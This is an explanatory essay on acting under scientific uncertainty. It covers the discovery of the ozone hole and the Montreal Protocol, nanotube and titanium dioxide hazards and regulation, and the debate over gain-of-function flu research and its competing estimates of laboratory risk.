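The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the late 1950s, originally to help forecast the weather and study how air circulates. Its instrument, a Dobson spectrophotometer, measures the ozone overhead by how much ultraviolet light gets through. By the late 1970s there was a backlog of handwritten readings, and Jonathan Shanklin, a recent physics graduate, wrote the programs to process them.

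Newspapers were then reporting that spray cans and Concorde might destroy the ozone layer. For an open day in 1983, Shanklin prepared a graph to reassure visitors that ozone levels were the same as 20 years earlier. Overall levels were the same, but the spring values looked lower each year. Spring ozone over Antarctica varies with the weather, so the apparent decline was not convincing by itself. It became obvious when the team plotted the lowest 11-day average of each spring.

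Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in *Nature* in May 1985 that spring ozone over Halley had fallen sharply since the late 1970s, while CFCs in the atmosphere had risen. Farman proposed a chemical explanation. The next year NASA scientists published satellite measurements showing that the loss covered all of Antarctica. The lowest October values had dropped by 40% between 1975 and 1984.

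NASA's software marked satellite readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but kept them, contrary to the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its computers had thrown the low readings away. (About 300 Dobson units is normal, and 100 is as much ozone as would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) In 1984 NASA scientists noticed that the suspect readings were piling up over Antarctica each October. They checked them against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which wrongly showed normal ozone. By the time the British paper appeared, they had worked out that the satellite was probably right and had submitted a summary for a conference that August. The filter and the faulty check delayed them, but because NASA had saved the data, they could then map the hole back to the 1970s.

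The British record almost ended for a different reason. In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey considered stopping the ozone measurements at Halley to save money, because the readings didn't seem to be changing.

No model had predicted anything like the Antarctic ozone hole. The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are common at 40 kilometres but scarce lower down, so the models predicted the greatest proportional loss at high altitude. In 1981 they showed CFCs slightly increasing ozone throughout the lower stratosphere, except near the winter pole. The Antarctic loss occurred between 12 and 24 kilometres and reached 95% at some heights, according to WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989).

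The models had included reactions between gases but not those on cloud surfaces. In the Antarctic winter, strong winds circle the continent and trap air that gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the compounds that lock up chlorine react with each other and release it in forms that sunlight can easily break apart. When the sun returns in September, there is 50 to 100 times as much reactive chlorine as usual. At such concentrations, chlorine monoxide molecules can react with each other, so the destruction of ozone no longer depends on loose oxygen atoms.

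In 1981 the Chemical Manufacturers Association had argued that the forecasts were doubtful partly because nobody had measured chlorine nitrate, one of the compounds involved, in the stratosphere. The gap in knowledge was real, but the chemistry that was not yet understood caused a much larger loss than anyone had forecast. Johnston and colleagues, writing just before chemists had absorbed the news from Halley, hoped that "omission of critical steps is now less likely". Molina and Rowland had been right about which chemicals were dangerous and roughly why, but chemists had been wrong about where and when the damage would first appear and how bad it would be.

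### From Vienna to a full phase-out

The order of events matters for judging what persuaded governments to act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | In the Vienna Convention, governments agree to cooperate on ozone research, with no limits on CFCs |
| May 1985 | Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin report the loss over Halley |
| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole from southern Chile |
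| 16 September 1987 | In the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agree to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s |
| March 1988 | An international panel reports the first significant decline outside Antarctica |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to end the use of CFCs by 2000 |
| November 1992 | Governments bring the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996 |

When diplomats met in Montreal, scientists still had competing explanations for the hole. Some thought that changes in air circulation or in solar activity had caused it. The aircraft largely settled the question by measuring chlorine monoxide and ozone together. As the planes flew into the hole, chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell. The scientists announced their first results at the end of September, two weeks after the signing. By 1989, WMO could report that the reactive chlorine and bromine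 in the air explained 60–100% of the rapid loss in September 1987. (Bromine, which comes mainly from chemicals used in fire extinguishers and pesticides, destroys ozone in a similar way.)

The panel that reported in March 1988 reanalysed the ground measurements and corrected for the seasons, the solar cycle and other natural changes. It found that winter ozone over the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 2.3% to 6.2% from 1969 to 1986. Earlier that month, DuPont had refused a request from US senators to stop making CFCs. Within two weeks of the panel's report, the company announced that it would phase them out.

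### Did theory or the hole persuade governments?

Many people describe the Montreal Protocol as the first treaty to restrict valuable chemicals on suspicion of harm. Governments signed it before scientists had agreed on what caused the Antarctic ozone hole and before anyone had found a significant decline in ozone elsewhere. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later insisted that the treaty was not a response to the hole. The negotiators used forecasts from models that did not include it. In the United States, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on the 1977 clause, and the agency agreed to a timetable for deciding whether to regulate.

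A less flattering account is that governments did little for a decade and acted only when the damage became visible. Before the hole was reported, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity instead, which would have cost its producers little. The two sides could not agree, so the Vienna Convention set no limits. Thirty months later, with satellite pictures of the hole in the newspapers, the same governments agreed to halve their use of the chemicals. The negotiators and their voters knew about the hole, whether or not it was included in the negotiators' calculations.

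Countries banned CFC sprays on theory alone because the alternatives were cheap, but did not ban CFCs in refrigeration because the alternatives seemed expensive or did not exist. Yet the lack of alternatives was partly a result of the lack of rules. In the 1970s, chemists developed and tested HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 in many refrigerators and car air conditioners, but nobody sold it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. Companies had no reason to build factories for a more expensive product while CFC-12 was legal.

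Once a rule was likely, the cost of restricting CFCs fell quickly. AT&T and Bell Laboratories spent a year on research in anticipation of the Montreal Protocol and announced in January 1988 that a cleaning fluid made from plant extracts could replace half of the CFC-113 used as a solvent. That May, American food packagers agreed to give up CFC-12 within a year. The cost of a restriction therefore depends partly on how hard companies are looking for replacements, and industry made its 1980 estimates when nobody was trying very hard to find them.

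The protocol's review clause is the best evidence for the precautionary account. It requires governments to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without further ratification. In October 1988 the United Nations Environment Programme set up four expert panels for the first review. Fifteen CFC producers also sponsored a study of the safety of the alternatives, which became an appendix to the scientific panel's report.

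Because they could revise the limits, negotiators did not have to agree in 1987 on whether the eventual ozone loss would be 2% or 20%. They could agree on a moderate cut, then tighten or loosen it as the evidence improved. In this respect the protocol resembles the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, except that later evidence on ozone was more alarming and the rules became stricter.

On balance, theory was enough to persuade a few countries to adopt an inexpensive restriction, but by March 1985 it had not been enough to produce an international limit. Countries agreed to a limit in 1987, probably because of the ozone hole, although nobody can know whether they would have done so without it. The complete phase-out came after scientists had measured ozone losses and confirmed their cause.

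### What the treaty prevented, and what the delay cost

Researchers who simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing found severe ozone loss around the globe by the middle of this century. The EPA estimated that full implementation of the Montreal Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths and more than 45 million cataracts in the United States alone. It valued these health benefits at about $4.2 trillion from 1990 to 2165. These totals depend on assumptions about emissions and behaviour far into the future, but the treaty would be justified even if they were ten times too high, especially since few consumers noticed the switch away from CFCs.

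Willi and colleagues examined how much better off the world would be if governments had acted in 1975. They assumed that every country replaced CFCs with chemicals and methods that were already available or soon would be, at about the speed later achieved under the protocol. For instance, spray manufacturers would have almost entirely stopped using CFCs at once, and better servicing would have reduced leaks from refrigerators. They then calculated how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have reached the stratosphere.

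| Outcome | Effect of acting in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Peak chlorine and bromine, middle latitudes | About 20% lower |
| Peak chlorine and bromine, polar regions | About 30% lower |
| Recovery of the ozone layer, middle latitudes | About 20 years earlier |
| Recovery of the Antarctic hole | About 25 years earlier |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, 1975–2000 | Lower by the equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |

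Even if CFC production had stopped when Molina and Rowland published, the ozone hole would still have formed, though smaller and shallower, because enough CFCs were already in the air or in existing equipment. Their warning therefore gave almost no lead time for the hole, although forecasters did not expect noticeable ozone losses until the middle of the twenty-first century.

The last row shows a benefit that hardly anyone was looking for in 1974. In 1975, Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The avoidable emissions equaled about 16% of the carbon dioxide that people released over those years.

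Willi and colleagues do not blame the governments of the time, since many scientists still doubted the theory and nobody could estimate the costs. Their scenario is technically plausible but politically optimistic, because it assumes that developing countries would have switched at the same time as rich ones, with no treaty to organize or pay for it. The 20 to 25 years are best read as the gap between what happened and what technology would have allowed, and a cautious government in 1975 could have closed only part of that gap.

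The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone is expected to return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

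A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

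Recovery could still take longer than planned. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up making other products, because its negotiators assumed only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that emissions of the exempted chemicals, together with space debris, could postpone recovery by up to a decade. Large regions, particularly in the Global South, have too few monitoring stations to detect such leaks. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments discussed building more stations but could not agree on how to run them.

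## Nanotechnology: judging new materials by their likeness to known hazards

In the early 2000s, some people feared that nanotechnology would produce microscopic machines that copied themselves without limit. Others worried that nanoparticles already on sale would damage the lungs of anyone who breathed them in. Nobody could examine the machines, because they did not exist, but toxicologists could compare some of the particles with asbestos, which had killed a great many people.

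### Grey goo

In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that would build objects one molecule at a time. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. *Molecular Manufacturing* (Freitas, 2006) describes the feared result, in which nanorobots live off the natural environment and turn it into copies of themselves all over the world. This is popularly called "grey goo". The idea reached a wide audience in 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that scientists should give up some lines of research.

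No government restricted nanotechnology because of grey goo. No assembler existed, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could build one. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon called fullerenes, argued in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one by one. Its fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit into the space where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, quotes Smalley's phrase "magic fingers" for what the job would need, in a rebuttal of his argument. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers.

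Baum (2003) introduced their last exchange, published in a chemistry magazine as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, which would limit the machines to roughly the materials that living things can make. Drexler envisioned something more like a dry factory. Neither had an experiment that could settle their disagreement.

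The cost-loss rule is of little help here. The possible loss was as large as a loss can be, nobody knew its probability, and the only restriction proposed was to give up large areas of chemistry and engineering. That would have been a large sacrifice, and it would have prevented little if other countries had carried on.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, further weakened the case for a restriction. Their paper's abstract, which Boing Boing (2004) reprinted, argues that a manufacturing system doesn't need to be able to travel, live off its surroundings, mutate or copy itself. Phoenix added that runaway machines could only come from a deliberate and difficult engineering effort. If so, grey goo was unlikely to arise by accident, though someone could build it as a weapon. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the scare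 had drawn attention away from more serious issues. Drexler was not neutral, since he wanted the research to continue, but that doesn't affect whether the argument about what a factory needs is correct.

The abilities that Phoenix and Drexler said a factory could do without also suggest what would have been a warning sign. A machine that assembled a copy of itself from parts its makers supplied would have been a weak sign, and one that used materials and energy it found outdoors would have been a strong one, especially if the copies could inherit changes. Bacteria can do all of this, which is one reason an escaped microbe was a more credible fear in 1974 than an escaped nanorobot was in 2004. Freitas suggested in 2000 that satellites watch for the heat that multiplying machines would give off, but that signal would appear only after the machines had started to spread, leaving very little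 lead time.

### Why nanotubes resemble asbestos

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder. Multi-walled nanotubes have several cylinders, one inside another. They are strong, conduct electricity and are useful in batteries. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) puts world production at more than 14,400 tons in 2022.

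In 1998 the journal *Science* asked in a headline whether nanotubes were "the next asbestos". The comparison had a good deal of evidence behind it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, Mearl Stanton in the United States and Friedrich Pott in Germany put many kinds of fibre into the chests or abdomens of laboratory animals, and Stanton's best-known study covered 72 materials. They concluded that a fibre's shape and durability mattered more than its chemistry. Toxicologists now explain the harm roughly as follows:

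1. A person inhales a fibre thin enough to travel deep into the lung.
2. The fibre reaches the mesothelium, the thin layer of cells that lines the chest cavity and covers the lungs.
3. Immune cells called macrophages try to swallow it. They can engulf a short fibre and carry it away. They cannot close around a long one, and their failed attempts ("frustrated phagocytosis") keep the tissue inflamed.
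4. If the fibre neither dissolves nor breaks, the inflammation goes on for years and can lead to mesothelioma, a cancer of this lining that rarely has any cause but asbestos.

Ahmed and colleagues describe two studies that had tested the explanation on lungs. In 1986, rats developed lung tumours after breathing long asbestos fibres but not after breathing short ones. In 1989, researchers compared the lungs of 78 people who had died of mesothelioma with those of 78 people who had died of other causes, and found that the risk of mesothelioma rose with the concentration of certain asbestos fibres longer than 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

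If the analogy held, long, straight, durable nanotubes would act like asbestos, and short or tangled ones would not. Researchers could test this without waiting for workers to fall ill.

### The mouse experiments of 2008

Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested the prediction by injecting mice with one of four samples of multi-walled nanotubes, two long and two short or tangled. Other mice got long asbestos, short asbestos or carbon black, a powder of roughly round particles. According to Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, the nanotube dose was 50 micrograms per mouse, injected into the abdomen, which has the same kind of lining as the chest. After one day and after seven, the team looked for inflammation and granulomas, the small lumps that form when the body walls off something it can't remove. Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos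 caused them.

A week is too short to see cancer, but Takagi, Hirose and colleagues had looked for it in Japan a few months earlier, in *Induction of mesothelioma in p53+/− mouse by intraperitoneal application of multi-wall carbon nanotube* (2008). They used mice with only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours, and gave them 3 milligrams of a commercial nanotube called MWCNT-7, 60 times Poland's dose. Critics objected to the cancer-prone mice and above all to the dose, so the team repeated the experiment with far less material and reported the results in *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (2012).

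| Year | Material injected | Dose per mouse | Mice with mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MWCNT-7 | 3,000 micrograms | 14 of 16 |
| 2008 | Blue asbestos | 3,000 micrograms | 14 of 18 |
| 2008 | Fullerenes (round carbon particles) | 3,000 micrograms | None |
| 2012 | MWCNT-7 | 300 micrograms | 19 of 20 |
| 2012 | MWCNT-7 | 30 micrograms | 17 of 20 |
| 2012 | MWCNT-7 | 3 micrograms | 5 of 20 |

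The last row shows that at a thousandth of the original dose, a quarter of the mice still developed mesothelioma, and all the others had abnormal growths that can precede it. This answers most of the objection about dose. The choice of mice matters less than it may seem, because this strain does not normally get mesothelioma.

Injection shows that a material can cause cancer once it reaches the lining, which makes it a hazard in toxicologists' terms. The size of the risk also depends on how much of the material would get there from factory air, which injection can't measure. Later experiments provided some of the missing evidence. In 2013, mice that inhaled droplets containing long nanotubes had inflammation and scarring on the chest lining six weeks later, while mice that inhaled short or tangled tubes did not. In 2014, another team found that long tubes placed in the lungs moved into the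 chest cavity.

### Exposure limits and a cancer classification

In 2008 Takagi and colleagues advised employers to keep exposure well controlled until scientists understood the tubes better. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government agency that researches workplace hazards, recommended that workers breathe no more than 1 microgram of nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. The binding US limit for carbon black is 3,500 times higher. NIOSH based its limit on inflammation and scarring in the lungs of animals, without relying on the cancer results, and set it at the lowest concentration that laboratories could reliably measure. NIOSH can only recommend limits, so employers did not have to comply.

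The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) assessed carbon nanotubes in 2014. It placed MWCNT-7 in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", as The Synergist reported in *IARC Monograph Evaluates Carbon Nanotubes, Silicon Carbide* (2017). It judged every other carbon nanotube "not classifiable" because the evidence was too weak to decide, but a manufacturer could easily present that judgment as evidence of safety.

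Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues (2024), in *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*, have since given multi-walled nanotubes high priority for a new evaluation between 2025 and 2029, because of new studies of cancer in animals and of how the tubes might cause it. The evaluation has no date yet, and the meetings that IARC (2026) announced in July, which run to October 2027, cover cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium instead.

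### A moratorium, new-substance rules and voluntary reporting

In 2002 and 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organization known for opposing genetically modified crops, had already called for much stronger action, a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials until governments had worked out how to assess them. Almost no toxicological research on manufactured nanoparticles existed at the time, and the group treated this lack of knowledge as the reason to stop production. It did not distinguish materials that resembled asbestos from those that didn't.

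In 2003, the British government asked two national academies, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study nanotechnology. Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and it rejected a moratorium. But the academies recommended some precautions without waiting for proof of harm. They wanted regulators to treat a chemical in the form of nanoparticles or nanotubes as a new substance, which the manufacturer would have to test, even if the same chemical was already on sale in larger pieces. They also wanted factories and laboratories to handle nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and an independent scientific committee to approve them before companies put them in consumer products.

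This was a sensible use of weak evidence. Ordinary carbon powder had a long safety record, but the academies argued that nobody should assume the record applied to needle-shaped carbon. The measures were also cheap compared with a moratorium, and they would have produced the missing data.

Governments followed the advice slowly. In the United States, the EPA began in January 2008 by asking companies to volunteer information. In the first year, 29 companies described 123 materials. The EPA estimated that around 90% of the nanoscale materials probably on the market had gone unreported. Andrew Maynard, who helped with the Edinburgh experiment, complained to Van Noorden about under-reporting in both the American and British schemes (*Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*). Maynard also said that little was known about which types of nanotube were in commercial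 products, so regulators could not tell who was in danger even from a clear result in mice. The EPA made reporting compulsory in 2017.

The European Union adopted compulsory rules earlier, though they mostly required companies to provide information. Cosmetics companies have had to print "nano" after the name of any nanoscale ingredient since 2013, and food companies since 2014. Since 2020, companies that register a chemical under REACH have had to supply separate safety data for its nanoscale forms. The academies had asked for something close to this in 2004.

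### Titanium dioxide in food and in the air

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paint, toothpaste, pills and, until 2022, many European sweets and sauces. It is an old material, but some of the particles in the food-grade version, E171, are smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre).

In 2016 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found no cause for concern in the amounts of titanium dioxide people ate, though it asked for more tests and for data on particle size. It changed its position in 2021. According to EFSA's *Titanium dioxide*, the evidence of general toxic effects was inconclusive, but the agency could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, so it could not set a safe daily intake.

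New research was only part of the reason. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022) explains that the 2021 assessment followed new guidance on nanomaterials. The assessors therefore treated E171 partly as a nanomaterial and counted studies of a similar material, titanium dioxide nanoparticles, as evidence against it. These included studies from before 2016 that the agency had not identified as relevant in its first assessment.

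The Commission banned E171 from food in January 2022, although EFSA had identified no immediate health concern. In the EU, if nobody can confirm that a food additive is safe, that is "sufficient to warrant a ban", according to the European Commission's *Goodbye E171* (2022). The ban is still in force but does not cover medicines. The European Medicines Agency had warned that reformulating so many pills would almost certainly cause serious shortages, so the Commission let drug companies keep using the pigment for the time being. White sweets and white pills can contain the same particles, and the evidence about them is the same, but the pigment is much harder to do without in pills.

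Regulators in Britain and Canada looked at largely the same studies as the EU and reached a different conclusion, and in 2023 so did the international expert committee that advises on food additives. Their evidence of safety was not much better than EFSA's, but they were less willing to treat an unresolved doubt about DNA damage as a reason to withdraw an additive.

A second dispute concerned inhaling the powder. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a carcinogen. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee supported a weaker version, and in 2019 the Commission classified certain fine powders as "suspected" of causing cancer when inhaled. Pigment makers and users challenged the classification in court.

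The case depended on one experiment in which rats developed tumours after breathing titanium dioxide dust. If rats inhale enough of almost any dust, their lungs fill up and stop clearing it, and tumours that appear in that state may be weak evidence about the substance itself. To decide whether the rats' lungs had been overloaded in this way, the committee needed to know how much space the dust took up in them. It used a density suited to solid particles, but titanium dioxide particles form clumps with gaps inside, so the same weight of dust takes up more room than the committee had assumed.

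The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because of this error. France and the Commission appealed, and the Advocate General, who advises the higher court, sided with them, according to a legal commentary published by Chambers. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless rejected the appeals. It explained in *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) that the General Court had gone too far in deciding for itself what density was appropriate, but was right that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors. That December, a *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union confirmed that the classification no longer applied.

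The ban stood but the courts struck down the warning classification, even though the cost-loss rule suggests that the lighter measure should survive on weaker evidence. This happened because EFSA had only to say that it could not confirm safety, whereas the chemicals committee had to defend a positive finding of hazard against companies with good lawyers and toxicologists. Neither court found that breathing the powder is safe.

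### Did the analogy work as a trigger?

The comparison with asbestos worked very well as a way of deciding what to test. It identified the dangerous tubes by their shape before anyone had reported a case of cancer, and the injection experiments supported it. It worked less well as a trigger for action, mainly because no agency had said in 1998 what it would do if long nanotubes scarred the lining of a mouse. When they did, ten years later, officials had to start working out what the result meant and who was responsible, while production kept growing.

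The absence of human cases since then is weak evidence that nanotubes are safe. Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after a person first breathes asbestos, so if nanotubes act the same way, workers exposed in 2005 might not fall ill until the 2030s or 2040s.

Critics of the early campaigns rightly objected that the word "nanomaterial" groups materials by size, when many of them have nothing else in common. Fullerenes and nanotubes are both nanoscale carbon, yet in the 2008 experiment 14 mice developed cancer after receiving nanotubes and none did after receiving the same weight of fullerenes. The moratorium that the ETC Group wanted would have stopped both materials. Shoppers can likewise learn from a "nano" label that the particles are small, but not whether they are dangerous.

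Regulators can avoid this problem by testing for shape and durability instead of size. In a 2018 experiment that Ahmed and colleagues review, researchers injected rats with seven kinds of multi-walled nanotube. All 51 rats that received one of the four straight kinds developed mesothelioma. Two of the 41 rats that received one of the three tangled kinds also developed it, but the researchers thought those tumours had arisen spontaneously. Germany took this approach when it defined carcinogenic carbon tubes by their length, thickness and proportions in a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency. The agency's risk committee backed the proposal in 2022.

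A rule based on likeness to asbestos can still miss hazards that work differently. Ahmed and colleagues conclude from two-year studies of the lungs that thin, flexible nanotubes cause cancer in animals too, although the same sort of tube had looked harmless when researchers injected it. These tubes form tangles, which apparently harm the lung but not the lining of the chest. Resemblance to a known hazard is therefore a good reason to control exposure and start testing, but it is a poor way to decide which materials can go untested. For nanotubes, the most important tests expose animals' lungs to the material and follow the animals for two years, and these are also the slowest and most expensive tests.

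## Gain-of-function research: laboratory accidents and disputed risk estimates

In 2011, two research groups altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. This was *gain-of-function research*, which CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to cause more disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic. Laboratories keep some records of accidental infections, so critics and supporters could try to calculate the risk, but their estimates differed by a factor of tens of millions.

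The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that the two research groups wanted to find genetic changes that help the virus spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in nature. Scientists also alter viruses to develop vaccines, to find out whether a new drug will stop working, and to give laboratory animals a disease that resembles the human one.

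Most gain-of-function research could not start a pandemic. Two leading critics, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby, consider the term "gain of function" too broad. They object to a small part of the field, the creation of new microbes that would probably both spread efficiently among people and make them seriously ill.

### The bird flu papers

Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the two groups. Fouchier called his creation "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The journals *Science* and *Nature* asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, to review the two papers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously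 withheld the results of an approved, publicly funded project at this stage because of possible misuse.

The board advised the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said the possible harm from publishing in full outweighed the benefits. In March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing from the researchers, the board reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's.

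One reason the board changed its mind was that Fouchier now described the virus as less alarming. It spread less easily between ferrets than seasonal flu does, and the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Michael Imperiale, a member of the board, said the first version of the paper had led members to believe otherwise. The board was responding to a clearer account of the same experiment.

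In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day halt on H5N1 experiments that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals. They extended the halt several times, and it lasted a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that they defended the safety of their work throughout and wanted time for public discussion. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had asked for better evidence about the hazards or ways to contain them. The flu researchers named no finding that would end their halt or make it permanent, and they resumed when they judged that enough countries had settled their rules.

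### Accidents in other laboratories

The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of mistakes in federal laboratories, none of which involved gain-of-function research. In June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent anthrax bacteria to laboratories with weaker protection, wrongly believing the bacteria were dead. In July, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus. The CDC also disclosed that it had contaminated a sample of a milder flu virus with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory.

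The pause stopped new federal funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are deadly diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause exempted most work on natural strains. NIH identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause.

The accidents revealed a weakness in the argument that good equipment prevents escapes. The CDC was one of the best-equipped institutions in the world, yet in the anthrax and flu incidents, and in an Ebola mix-up that December, its staff carried dangerous material out of high containment because they thought it was harmless. Airtight cabinets cannot prevent this mistake, and people who receive the material may have no reason to protect themselves.

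But the accidents did not measure the probability of an escape, because nobody had counted how many times staff had handled such material correctly, and nobody fell ill. The accidents also could not show whether an altered flu virus would spread, since anthrax hardly ever passes between people. They were strong evidence against the claim that serious mistakes happen once in a million years, but they could not show whether an infection is likely once in 100 years of a laboratory's work or once in 1,000.

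### Multiplying the factors

Two months into the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk by multiplying three quantities:

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths if it does

For the first factor, they used American records of work with especially dangerous agents, which showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or 0.2% for each year a laboratory operates. For the second, they took a range of 5% to 60% from models of how flu spreads. For the third, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past ones had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

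These figures give each laboratory a 0.01% to 0.1% annual chance of starting a pandemic and an expected annual toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000. Ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. A second set of records, from NIH's own infectious-disease laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. Using this rate makes the estimated pandemic risk higher.

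Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and gave reasons why the true risk might be lower or higher. Flu laboratories often take more precautions than level 3 requires, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes the infection rate for level 3 look lower than it was.

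Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that averages from other laboratories were a poor guide to the risk in Rotterdam, where ten people had access to a purpose-built facility. He started from the same American records but adjusted them for his laboratory's precautions and the properties of the virus.

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
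| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | Less than 0.00025–0.003% |
| Chance of starting an outbreak, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Far less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Share of humanity infected | 24–38% | Unrealistic; no figure given |
| Deaths among those infected | 1–60% | Unrealistic; no figure given |

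Fouchier pointed out that 33 billion years is several times the age of the Earth, and called the risk negligible.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. Eight adjustments account for the gap, and Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed all of them in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

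| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses (there were none) | 4 | The record is too short; such infections have happened in other countries |
| Count by worker with access, not by laboratory | About 3 | Many people with access are seldom there |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
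| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | The vaccine may not match, and the original records already include vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Somebody has to notice the exposure |
| Treated, vaccinated workers give off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | Arbitrary, and again somebody has to notice |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Contradicts the stated purpose of the research |

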